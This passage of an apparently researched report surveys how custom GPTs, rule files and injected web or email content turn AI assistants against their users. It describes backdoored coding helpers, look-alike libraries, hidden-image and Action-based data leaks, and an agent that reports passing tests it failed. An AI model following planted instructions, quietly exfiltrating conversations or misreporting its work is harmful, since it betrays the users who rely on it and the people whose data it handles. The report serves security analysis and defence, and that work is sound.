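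A hostile library is harder to see. Programmers usually rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that the computer downloads by name from a public collection. An attacker can upload a library whose name differs by a letter or two from a popular one's. If it does everything the real library does and something harmful as well, the finished program works normally. Someone who reads the program will find only a slightly wrong name, because the harmful code is in the library.

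### The coding helpers of January 2024

Antebi and colleagues demonstrated all of these with five custom GPTs that posed as programming helpers. They also built the IT helper with the false login link and a therapy assistant that passed on users' messages.

| Custom GPT | What the user asked for | What the answer contained |
|---|---|---|
| PHP Expert | Code to check a login against a database | Working code open to SQL injection |
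| C Expert | Code to log in to a website | Working code open to a buffer overflow |
| JAVA Code Assistant | A tidier version of the user's own code | Advice to install an older, vulnerable version of Java, and code that exploited a known flaw |
| Python Expert | Code to log in to a website | Code that also wiped the Windows folder, so that the computer would stop working |
| Notebook Converter | The user's code in a different format | Code that loaded a look-alike of torch, a popular machine learning library |

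The Java helper relied on Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in late 2021 in a widely used logging component. Newer versions had fixed it, so the GPT first had to persuade the user to use an older one. A programmer might well wonder why tidying up code requires older software. A user of the Python helper would notice the damage immediately, but too late to prevent it. A user of the PHP helper who only tested whether the login worked would see nothing wrong.

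The researchers present one conversation for each GPT and describe no trigger, so these demonstrations fall under always-on instructions. They show that a GPT could deliver such code in early 2024, but not how often it would have or how many programmers would have used the code.

### Why a store could still miss them

ChatGPT's review of the transcripts flagged all five coding helpers, though it had missed the false login link. It also named the type of attack and pointed to where it occurred in the conversation. Code suits this check because the evidence is in the transcript. The check of the GPTs' instructions and settings also caught all five.

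Malicious apps would be harder to catch in a real store. Antebi and colleagues caution that their defenses cover only the simple case, in which the builder writes malicious instructions but doesn't otherwise try to get around the checks. Models used as reviewers usually missed the less obvious rules that Chen and colleagues tested two years later. Reviewing transcripts can also fail, because a test conversation without the trigger would contain only good code.

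Some applications are never listed in a store. In January 2024, builders who wanted to stay anonymous could not publish a GPT in OpenAI's store, but they could share it by link. Users saw nearly the same page either way.

Finding a security weakness in a coding helper's output proves little about the builder's intent. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined automation scripts from three AI platforms, of the kind a non-expert might request, and found security weaknesses in every one. A store that banned every coding helper with flawed output would therefore ban many made by honest builders.

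### Instruction files that programmers share

Programmers now often work with assistants that read and edit a whole project. To avoid repeating their preferences, programmers put them in a rule file, a text file in the project that the assistant reads at the start of each session. It works much like a system prompt, except that the user can open it. Many programmers download rule files that somebody else wrote.

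In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack it called the "Rules File Backdoor" (Karliner, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*). The rules file appeared to contain harmless advice about writing web pages, but it also held text that the assistant could read and a person could not see on screen. When the user asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page, it added a line that loads a script from an outside site and didn't mention the addition in its reply. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, did the same, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*.

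An outside script is a program that each visitor's browser fetches from another site and runs when the page opens. Whoever controls that site can later replace a harmless script with a harmful one without touching the developer's project again.

Karliner calls the attack virtually invisible. That is true of the instruction and the assistant's reply, but a developer who read the page's code could see the added line. The instruction was always active, as in the coding GPTs, and Karliner gives no success rate.

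A bad rule file affects everyone who uses an assistant on the project, and it often survives when another team copies the project as a starting point. *Takedown* (2025) found that all but one of the coding agents it examined load rule files without notifying the user. Skills can spread in a similar way, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) cites a count of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on one registry.

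Few people seem to check these files. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 of Cursor's older rule files for *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*. Of these, 67.3% had not changed since they were created, and 95.8% had each been handled by only one person. But most of the projects were small and had one maintainer, so a typical bad file would reach few people. A bad file is dangerous mainly when it is in a popular template or one of the few large projects.

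### How the companies responded

Pillar told Cursor about the problem on February 26, 2025. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub heard about it on March 12 and answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub later did more to protect users. On May 1, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden text, and its announcement referred readers to Pillar's report. For its Copilot coding agent, GitHub now shows which files guided the agent and tries to remove invisible text before the agent reads it. The agent can only propose changes to the main version of a project, and GitHub prevents the person who requested a proposal from approving it. On projects that require approval, someone else therefore has to review the change.

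The warning and the filter deal with text that people can't see, so they don't catch a harmful rule written in visible text, which a developer could easily skim past in a long file of formatting advice.

### How often agents follow a bad rule file

More recently, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the look-alike library attack by adding a rule to otherwise legitimate rule files that told the agent to replace a particular library with the attacker's version. The rule was a backdoor because it took effect only when the user's task called for that library, so users triggered it just by asking for ordinary work.

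The researchers write the agent's input as

X = ⟨s, q, r, C⟩

where s is the system prompt, q the user's request, r the rule file and C any other files from the project. The attack changes only r. To measure it, they took the tasks in which the agent would normally load the genuine library and counted how often it loaded the hostile one instead. They kept the test libraries on a private server, and the payload was a harmless printed message.

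Across five libraries and five models, the attack succeeded in 79% of tasks on average. When the same rule was used on well-known products, the attack succeeded in 69% to 98% of tasks on Cursor, depending on the library and the model, and in 31% to 59% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate was only 19% when the agent had to revise a large existing project, perhaps because the rule was a small part of what the agent read. That figure comes from 43 tasks, but it may be the best guide to professional work. The researchers had switched off the steps at which a person would normally approve the agent's actions.

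When the rest of the agent stayed the same, more capable models followed the bad rule more often, as in the 2024 experiments on false labels. More popular libraries were harder to replace. Wang and colleagues think this is because models saw more correct uses of these libraries in training.

According to records of Claude Code's work, the attack succeeded in 27 of the 87 tasks that called for the numerical library NumPy. In three of those 27, the agent recognized the rule as an attack and followed it anyway, apparently because it treated the rule file as an authority. In another 33 tasks, it wrote the hostile library's name, got an error because the library wasn't installed yet, and went back to the real one. It refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and silently ignored the rule in 11. The agent therefore initially followed the rule in 60 tasks, more than twice the number in which the attack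 succeeded.

Automated scanners were poor at detecting tampered rule files. Wang and colleagues tested five scanners on 100 clean files and 100 tampered ones. One scanner missed every tampered file. The scanner that caught the most still missed 20, and it wrongly flagged 34 clean files. A rule file consists of instructions to an AI, so a scanner that looks for such instructions will find them in clean files too.

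By contrast, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a smaller study, gave three current coding agents projects in which a file recommended an invented library that the job didn't need. The agents added it in only 1 of 45 runs. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues had optimized the wording of their rule and put it in the file that agents are supposed to obey, whereas Dhuri's recommendation was just bad advice in the project. The difference suggests that current agents can resist a casual suggestion, but it gives little evidence that they would resist a determined attacker.

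### Whether developers notice

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether programmers catch planted weaknesses, reported in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. They gave three short tasks to 30 professional developers, 12 of whom worked in security. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's address by running a system command. Ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had one that suggested how to finish a line, and ten had no AI tool.

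Both tools used a model that the researchers had trained to suggest insecure code when a trigger appeared. The triggers were ordinary terms from the tasks, so the developers activated them just by doing the work. The backdoor was in the model's weights, but the developers would have seen much the same thing if a hidden prompt had caused the insecure code.

The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each weakness.

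| Weakness | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes lines | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Visitors can add their own system commands | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool made the same mistake, so there is no sign that the planted code made things worse. In the other tasks, the code-writing tool seems to have had a large effect, though the exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only ten people.

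The developers without a tool were not especially careful about security. Several copied an example from the web that happened to be secure, and in the command task most avoided the weakness by leaving a setting at its safe default. One person admitted to writing a secure database query by accident. The code-writing tool did harm partly because its users mostly didn't search the web, where they might have found these safe examples.

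Security experts did no better overall. With the code-writing tool, none of the four experts produced a secure encryption key, and three of the four accepted the weak database code. Several participants said they had checked whether the code worked, and one expert blamed the time limit. Participants might take more care in their real jobs, where mistakes have consequences, but those jobs have deadlines too.

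Newer agents produce far more code than the 2023 tools, which makes it harder to read it all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Only 56% said they inspect the list of changes, where an added script or a misspelled library would appear.

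Reading the code also comes too late for some payloads. An agent can run commands while it works, so it can delete files before there is any finished code to review. Agents often ask for approval first, but 64% of the respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% did this. People who had heard of security incidents involving agents approved actions this way more often than others, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents. These habits are self-reported, and the actual ones may be worse.

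### From the developer to everyone else

Suppose the developer with the flawed login page is building a website for a clinic with 5,000 patients. The hidden instruction misled only the developer, but an attacker who exploits the flaw could steal every patient's medical records. The patients never used the assistant and probably don't know that an AI wrote part of the site. The developer can fix the page in an afternoon, but that won't make records that were already stolen private again.

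The encryption task in Oh and colleagues' experiment carries the same risk. If a program encrypts every social security number with one key and stores that key in its own code, anyone who gets the code and the data can read every number.

Coding agents also search a project for existing examples to follow, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that they can copy weaknesses from old code into new code. If so, deleting a bad rule file would not be enough, because the agent could keep copying the weak code it had already written under that rule.

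### What an inspection can find

Unlike a slanted opinion, code stays in the project, where others can inspect it without knowing that a hidden instruction exists. A colleague can read the code for a flawed login page a year later, a scanning program can search it, and a tester can attack a copy to see whether the weakness is real.

AI can help review code. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, a review by Claude consistently identified common weaknesses that a non-expert would not have seen. But the reviewer should be separate from the assistant that wrote the code, because a hidden rule can also make an application call flawed code safe, as Chen and colleagues showed. Even an honest agent's account of its own work can mislead. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent read an ordinary line in a rule file too strictly and added a requirement that nobody had asked for. In 11 of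 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but the code failed more than half of Dhuri's tests.

Inspecting code is much more likely to reveal a weakness than its cause. People make the same mistakes, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of weakness that was significantly more common in code changes proposed by AI agents than in those proposed by people. Passwords and similar secrets written into the code were less common, appearing in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the human ones. A developer who finds a planted weakness will therefore probably mistake it for an ordinary error, fix it and keep using the same assistant, which may then write it again.

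With a rule file, unlike a custom GPT, the developer can make the same request several times with the instructions and several times without them, then compare the code.

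## Leaking the conversation through images the chat page loads

A user whose conversation has leaked usually has nothing to check afterward, unlike a developer who can reread code they suspect was planted. The answer on the screen can be correct and helpful even while a copy of the question goes to a stranger. For most of 2023, a hidden instruction could make ChatGPT leak a conversation this way through an image too small to see.

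### How a picture can carry data

Language models write plain text. They format it with markdown, a set of simple marks that the chat page converts into headings, bold type or pictures. Two asterisks on each side of a word, for example, make it bold. To show a picture, the model writes a reference containing the picture's web address. When the page displays the answer, the browser fetches the picture from that address without the user clicking anything.

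To fetch a picture, the browser sends a request to the computer that stores it. The request includes the picture's full address, which can contain extra text after the site's name. Websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so whoever runs the site can read the extra text later.

Suppose a user tells a budgeting assistant that she earns $52,000 a year and owes $9,000 on a credit card. The builder's instructions tell the model to include an image from the builder's server in its reply and to put her figures in the image's address. The model writes some sensible advice and adds the image link. When the page displays the reply, the browser requests the image, and the server records the address with the figures in it. The server can return a single transparent pixel, so the user sees only the advice.

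### The first reports

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the problem at the end of March 2023. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found it independently a few days later, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*. Custom GPTs did not exist yet, so neither had dishonest builders in mind at first.

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack in which a website secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies. A visitor who pastes the text into ChatGPT pastes the instructions too. ChatGPT then adds an invisible picture to its answer, and the picture's address contains part of the conversation. The instructions could also make ChatGPT do this in every later answer in the same chat.

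The attack did not always work, because ChatGPT can respond differently to the same input. Samoilenko found it fairly easy to extract the user's previous message or a piece of code, but very difficult to extract passwords or access keys. A user might notice something odd if ChatGPT was writing slowly. The report gives no success rates. Samoilenko suggested, but did not test, a backdoor with a trigger that would make the attack act only on messages with sensitive content.

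Samoilenko thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from showing markdown images. OpenAI said that showing them was a feature and that it did not plan to address the problem, SecurityWeek reports. But Microsoft fixed the same weakness in Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported it. Google and Anthropic also released fixes for their chatbots.

### Saved instructions and a game of tic-tac-toe

Later in 2023, OpenAI let users save custom instructions, which ChatGPT added to every exchange. In *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, a saved instruction made ChatGPT send a short summary of each message and reply to an outside server. Rehberger compared this to the forwarding rules that intruders set up in other people's email accounts. An intruder needs to get in only once to receive copies until the owner finds the rule.

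With custom GPTs, an attacker no longer needed to get into anyone's account, because the builder writes the instructions and users come to the application on their own. By November 13, 2023, Rehberger had built a custom GPT that stole data and had reported it to OpenAI. It was called "The Thief" and offered to play tic-tac-toe. Before the game, it asked for the player's email address, supposedly to personalize the experience, and for a password as part of a "security process". It sent whatever the player typed to an outside server through a hidden image.

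OpenAI's automatic check blocked the first version of the GPT, whose instructions contained openly suspicious words. Rehberger edited the instructions, and the GPT passed. He made it available only by link so that strangers wouldn't find it in the store.

OpenAI closed the report on November 15 as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up inquiries, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. Rehberger published the demonstration on December 12.

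The instructions in both demonstrations were always on. The saved instruction acted on every exchange, and the game asked every player for a password. Rehberger didn't recruit players, so nobody knows how many people would have entered a real password.

### What the player could see

Players could see the GPT ask for a password, and many would wonder why tic-tac-toe needs one, but they couldn't see the password being sent because the image was hidden and the GPT didn't mention it. A player could have found the image request in the browser's developer tools, which list everything the page loads, but few people keep those open while playing a game.

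Some applications could collect private information without asking for anything odd. People tell a budgeting assistant their income and a health assistant their symptoms because the application needs the information to help them. If a builder gave such an application the same hidden instruction, users would see no unusual request to warn them. They could also do little about the leak afterwards, because they can't change their medical history the way a player who realizes what happened can change a stolen password.

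### Why the fix belongs to the page

The model produces only text, the response r in the earlier notation, and no data leaves through the picture until a page or an app turns that text into a request. If the page doesn't load the picture, the reference is harmless, whoever told the model to write it. A platform could instead tell the model never to write such references, but the builder could tell it the opposite, and the platform would have to rely on the model to follow the platform's instruction every time.

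Microsoft fixed its chat page in 2023 with a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which sites a page may load things from. In December 2023, OpenAI instead made the ChatGPT page check a picture's address with OpenAI's server before showing the picture. The page did not load the picture if the check found the address unsafe. The Thief had still worked in a live demonstration with a volunteer the day before Rehberger noticed the change.

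OpenAI's fix was incomplete. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that 9 of 36 test addresses on an outside server still passed the check, for no obvious reason. Rehberger could use them to leak a two-letter word, though the method was slow and a user would have been more likely to notice it. The check also ran only in the web version, so the iPhone app still loaded the pictures. OpenAI had to add the check to each app separately.

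In late 2025, the security company PromptArmor found a case that clearly shows the difference between what a model writes and what a page displays. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a mock banking application that used OpenAI's models to check customers' identities. One of its six data sources was web text in which an attacker had hidden instructions. The model followed them and wrote an answer with an image reference that contained the customer's data. A second model recognized the answer as malicious, and the application did not display it.

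The application then flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened it in OpenAI's log viewer, the page loaded the picture, which sent the customer's passport details and credit history to the attacker. The text was harmless until a page loaded its pictures, so refusing to display it on one page did not prevent the leak on another. Flagging the conversation even made the leak more likely, since developers are most likely to open flagged conversations. PromptArmor found the same weakness in several pages where developers test applications before release.

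PromptArmor reported the problem on November 17, 2025. On December 4, Bugcrowd, the outside firm that sorts such reports for OpenAI, closed the report as "Not Applicable", the same status The Thief had received two years earlier. OpenAI said it had never seen the original report. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the problem. On January 22, 2026, it reopened the report and said a fix was on the way.

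### Leaks that start with an outside document

The builder of the banking application was honest, as were the builders in most of the later cases. The harmful instructions came from an email, a web page or a link. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files, has had this problem repeatedly.

| Case | Where the instructions were | What the user did | What could leak |
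|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Copilot, 2025 | An email from outside the company | Asked Copilot a sensitive question about company matters | Internal company data |
| HuggingChat, reported December 2025 | A web page | Added the page to a chat that also contained an uploaded document | Financial data from the document |
| SearchLeak, Copilot, June 2026 | A link to a genuine Microsoft site | Clicked the link | The subject line of an email, which can contain a login code |
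| ReLeak, Copilot, December 2026 | An unread email | Made an ordinary request to Copilot | Confidential data from internal emails |

Copilot already had defenses when researchers found these leaks. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the email got past a filter for planted instructions and the picture got around the page's list of permitted sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses, so the browser contacted only Microsoft, whose service then contacted the attacker's server.

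SearchLeak used Bing in a similar way. It also exploited a delay in Copilot's clean-up step, which made picture references harmless only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture before the clean-up. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim would see Copilot "thinking" for a moment and perhaps an odd response. Varonis concludes that a page must clean up the text before displaying it.

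On December 3, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three attacks, together called ReLeak, only one of which used an image's address. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the data in that address also reached the attacker through Bing, so one careless service on a list of permitted sites can make the whole list unsafe.

Nobody seems to have used these flaws against real victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no customers harmed through EchoLeak, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the company found no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. The researchers behind ReLeak know of no attacks either, and Microsoft had closed all three routes by November 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft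 365 Copilot* (2026). The lack of known attacks is reassuring but not conclusive, because leaks that leave victims almost no trace are also hard for others to detect.

HuggingChat, a chat service from the AI company Hugging Face, loaded images from addresses that the model had written during the conversation, much as ChatGPT's page did in 2023. PromptArmor reported the problem to the company on December 1, 2025, got no response from its security team, and published the finding.

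Like chat pages, messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack load some content automatically. They often show a preview of any link in a message, and they request the linked address to make it. PromptArmor found that if an AI agent answers through such an app, an ordinary link can leak data before the user clicks it. Fixing the chat company's own page doesn't prevent this.

### What chat services do now

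OpenAI tightened its check around August 2025, after researchers had repeatedly found ways around it. One of them, the security company Tenable, had sent OpenAI a report in December 2024. OpenAI explained in January 2026 that ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's own web crawler has already found that exact address. The crawler is a program that records public pages and has no access to conversations. An address that contains one user's salary and credit card debt will almost certainly not be on the public web, so ChatGPT won't load it automatically.

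If the address fails, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI says that in some cases ChatGPT shows users the information that would be sent and asks them to confirm. These messages give users a sign they could recognize, which players of the tic-tac-toe game never had.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites too weak because many respectable sites forward visitors to other addresses. EchoLeak and SearchLeak support that view, although in both the trusted service fetched the attacker's address itself. OpenAI also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them without thinking.

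Developers who build their own chat pages have simpler options. They can remove picture references from answers, show answers as plain text, or set a content security policy. Each would have stopped The Thief's hidden image, but users would also have lost some or all of the useful pictures.

Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, calls the new rule a significant improvement but says that small amounts of information can still leak. Rehberger also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the protection or use it, which fairly describes what went wrong with the log viewer.

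Loading a picture can also reveal information about the user even if the picture's address contains nothing private. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was loading pictures from web pages it had summarized. The owner of such a page could learn the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and some details about their browser. OpenAI's rule may not prevent this, because it checks for private data in the address, and a fixed public address contains none. This reveals much less than a leaked conversation would, but the page's owner could work out roughly where the user is.

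### Builders and outsiders

Protections in the page work equally well against a dishonest builder and an outsider, because they apply no matter who asked for the picture. Other defenses help only against outsiders. Microsoft's filter checked for instructions in places where they don't belong, such as an email, so a filter of that kind would have no basis for flagging a builder's system prompt.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 show that chat pages still load images they shouldn't, but they all involve outsiders rather than builders. The main evidence of a builder leaking data this way is still The Thief, which predates OpenAI's first fix. A builder who tried the same thing in ChatGPT today would face a much stricter check.

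That check can't stop an application from asking for a password, though, and the answer can reach the builder without an image. A custom GPT can also send data out by contacting an outside service or, in some cases, by running code.

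## Leaking the conversation through tool calls and code execution

A custom GPT can send a conversation to its builder through Actions, without using a hidden picture. Actions is an OpenAI feature that lets builders connect a GPT to outside services. The builder chooses the service, which can be a server the builder runs.

### What an Action sends and what the user sees

To set up an Action, the builder writes a description of the service. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the description lists the server to contact, the operations it offers and the information the model should supply from the conversation, such as a city for a weather forecast.

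The request can contain much more than a city. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* set a limit of just under 100,000 characters, or about 16,000 words, which is more than most people type into a chat. A public GPT with Actions must link to a privacy policy, but a dishonest builder can provide one too.

ChatGPT can show an approval dialog before the data leaves. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that the dialog names the destination and shows the data, and the user decides whether to allow the transfer. OpenAI says only that users "may be asked" to approve.

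The builder has some control over how often the dialog appears. If the builder marks an operation as "consequential" (OpenAI's example is booking and paying for a hotel room), the dialog appears every time. If the builder marks it as not consequential, the dialog includes an "always allow" button. In *Custom GPTs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a builder complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation before every request, and another member recommended changing this setting. That builder may well have been honest, but a dishonest builder could also change the setting so that users get the "always allow" button.

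"Always allow" is risky in a conversation that becomes more personal. A user might click it when the request contains only a greeting, and the permission would then cover a later message about an illness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks this kind of permission as the most common way to reduce interruptions and the worst for long-term security. Microsoft also lets plugin developers for its Copilot agents change when a confirmation appears and customize its text.

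### The therapy assistant

One of the malicious GPTs that Antebi and colleagues built in 2024 was a therapy assistant called "Psychology", which invited people to share their feelings and worries. In the published conversation, the user asks to talk in private. The GPT appears to agree, then follows an always-active instruction to use an Action to send the message to an outside server, which stores it in the attacker's database.

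ChatGPT did ask for permission, but Antebi and colleagues expected that few users would open the request and look at the data, because people trust OpenAI's platform. They did not test this with users.

Reading the request might not have helped the user much. They would have seen their own words being sent to a server, which would seem normal to someone who assumes that an AI therapist needs an outside service. To become suspicious, they would have to know that ChatGPT can discuss feelings without one.

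Antebi and colleagues suggest that the platform scan outgoing requests for personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and alert the user when it finds any. Such a scan would miss much of what people tell a therapist, such as "I've started drinking again." They also suggest showing users what each request contains, which would help only those who read it.

### How people treat permission requests

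Researchers have since studied how people respond to such requests, though not with a GPT that was stealing data. The closest study is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which asked 203 US adults to decide what an imaginary assistant could share. The researchers took the answer options from custom GPTs and added "never share". Each participant made 20 decisions, and in five of them the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need. Every decision came with a warning that this could happen.

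The researchers also asked participants which data they thought each task needed. The table shows how often participants agreed to share data, either once or always.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

Whether participants shared a piece of data depended more on whether they believed the task needed it than on whether it actually did. When they wrongly thought the data was needed, they shared it about twice as often as when they recognized it as unnecessary. This favors the builder of a therapy or medical assistant, because almost anything a user says about their life could seem relevant.

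Participants withheld their social security number 46% of the time even when the task needed it. But they chose "always share" in 49% of decisions about health and fitness, compared with 22% in finance. Those who had named health as a privacy concern still chose it for health and fitness 45% of the time. No real data was at stake, which may have made people careless, but the researchers had started by asking about privacy to put participants on their guard.

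People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions exceeded the user's request. The 35 people in one group first set four standing rules each, covering spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. This group faced 245 excessive actions, and 148 of them (60%) went ahead, including 133 that participants approved when asked.

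A second group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, and its rate of blocking excessive ones was about 20 percentage points higher. Asking people less often therefore didn't make them more careful, although the two designs also differed in other ways.

Over a long session, however, people seem to pay less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these requests.

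Anthropic also found that actual users of the agent rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 3% rate does not prove that users were careless. Still, people seem to read more closely when a request concerns the result they want than when it concerns a technical step.

Smaller studies had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit more than trust.

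These results make Antebi and colleagues' guess plausible. A permission request would probably stop only a minority of the therapy assistant's users. It would still be useful because it shows where the data would go, and a single suspicious user could protect the others by reporting the GPT.

### Permissions in plugins

Actions do not transfer automatically when a creator moves a custom GPT to a plugin, so the creator has to set up a new connection. Plugins connect to outside services through apps. According to OpenAI, an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, information from ChatGPT's memory of the user, and the user's approximate location.

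The default permission is also different. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT normally approves low-risk actions itself and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. Some actions, such as sharing sensitive health or financial information, can need additional review, and users cannot choose "always allow" for actions that require it.

This is better than relying on the builder to say which operations are consequential. But users may see fewer requests, and their protection depends on ChatGPT recognizing that a message is sensitive. OpenAI's help page gives no figures on how often ChatGPT recognizes this. Users who don't want to rely on it can choose "always ask" where that option is available.

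### A leak at the end of the conversation

A GPT could also leak data through ChatGPT's built-in tools. In *Navigating the Hidden Risks of Custom GPT Configurations*, the security blogger joe-b-security describes a GPT called "Confide in Claire" that encouraged users to talk about what was troubling them. Its instructions told it to draw out sensitive information. When the user wrote something like "thank you" or "goodbye", it summarized the conversation and used ChatGPT's web browsing to send the summary to the blogger's server.

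Unlike the therapy assistant, Claire had a trigger, which makes it a prompt-level backdoor in the strict sense. Many people end a chat with thanks or a goodbye, which would set off the rule without any help from the attacker. By then they have said all they are going to say and are about to stop looking at the screen. A tester who asked a few questions and closed the window would see nothing wrong.

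A second GPT, "Senior Dev Reviewer", did the same with code that users gave it to check. The blogger gives no success rate for either GPT. A report sent through Bugcrowd was marked "Not Applicable", on the grounds that model safety was out of scope.

### The personal doctor

ChatGPT can also run code, for example to analyze an uploaded file. The code runs in a separate Linux environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. In March 2026, Check Point Research disclosed that data could still get out through a background network service that the environment needed to work normally.

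Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploads a PDF of laboratory results with the patient's name on it, describes symptoms and asks what the results mean. The GPT reads the file and gives a medical assessment, while an outside server receives the patient's name and the assessment.

No approval dialog appeared. ChatGPT shows that dialog when an Action sends data, and this GPT did not use an Action. Check Point adds that the model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it did not identify the step as a transfer it should resist or ask about.

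An attacker could exploit the same weakness without a custom GPT by getting someone to paste a malicious prompt into an ordinary chat, perhaps by advertising it as a productivity trick or a free way to unlock paid features. From then on, ChatGPT could send out a summary of each new message. The attacker could also send commands back through the connection and run them inside the environment, without the checks that apply to ChatGPT's normal answers.

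OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. Check Point does not give a success rate or say how long the weakness had existed or whether anyone had exploited it. It describes no trigger for the doctor GPT, so the demonstration belongs with the always-on instructions.

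### Stealing the assessment instead of the file

The doctor GPT needed to send only its assessment, not the PDF. A thief who cannot interpret a page of laboratory values would get more use from a few sentences on what may be wrong with a named person. Someone who collected thousands of these assessments could search them for a particular disease. Check Point makes the same point about the usefulness of financial conclusions and summaries of long contracts, where the model has already picked out what matters.

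The scan that Antebi and colleagues proposed would probably miss an assessment too, unless it also looked for names and medical terms. A patient could make the leak less damaging by removing their name from the PDF before uploading it, as long as they didn't mention their name in the chat. The assessment could also be wrong, and an employer who got hold of it would have no easy way to tell.

### Asking the assistant whether it leaked anything

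In Check Point's demonstration, the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location, although the server had already received the patient's details.

This was probably a mistake and not a planned lie. Check Point mentions no instruction to deny the transfer, and the model's answer rested on the assumption that no transfer was possible. But a dishonest builder could instruct a GPT to deny any transfer. Since a GPT that transfers nothing would give the same answer, a user learns almost nothing from a denial. A reliable answer would require a record of what left the system, which the user of a custom GPT does not have.

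### Leaks over several turns

A leaking assistant can also ask the user for any information it still lacks. Zhang and Pei (2026) studied this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* by training a backdoor into the weights of three downloadable models so that they would leak stored user data. Because the leaking was trained into the models, the success rates do not carry over to hidden instructions in a prompt.

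The triggers were ordinary words that the intended victims would use, such as the name of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, which a caregiver might well ask about. When one appeared, the agent looked up its stored information about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that resembled a web search. The server's reply looked like a normal search result but led the agent to ask the user for missing details. For example, a result about how connection quality varies by region and internet provider could lead it to ask a livestreamer about both.

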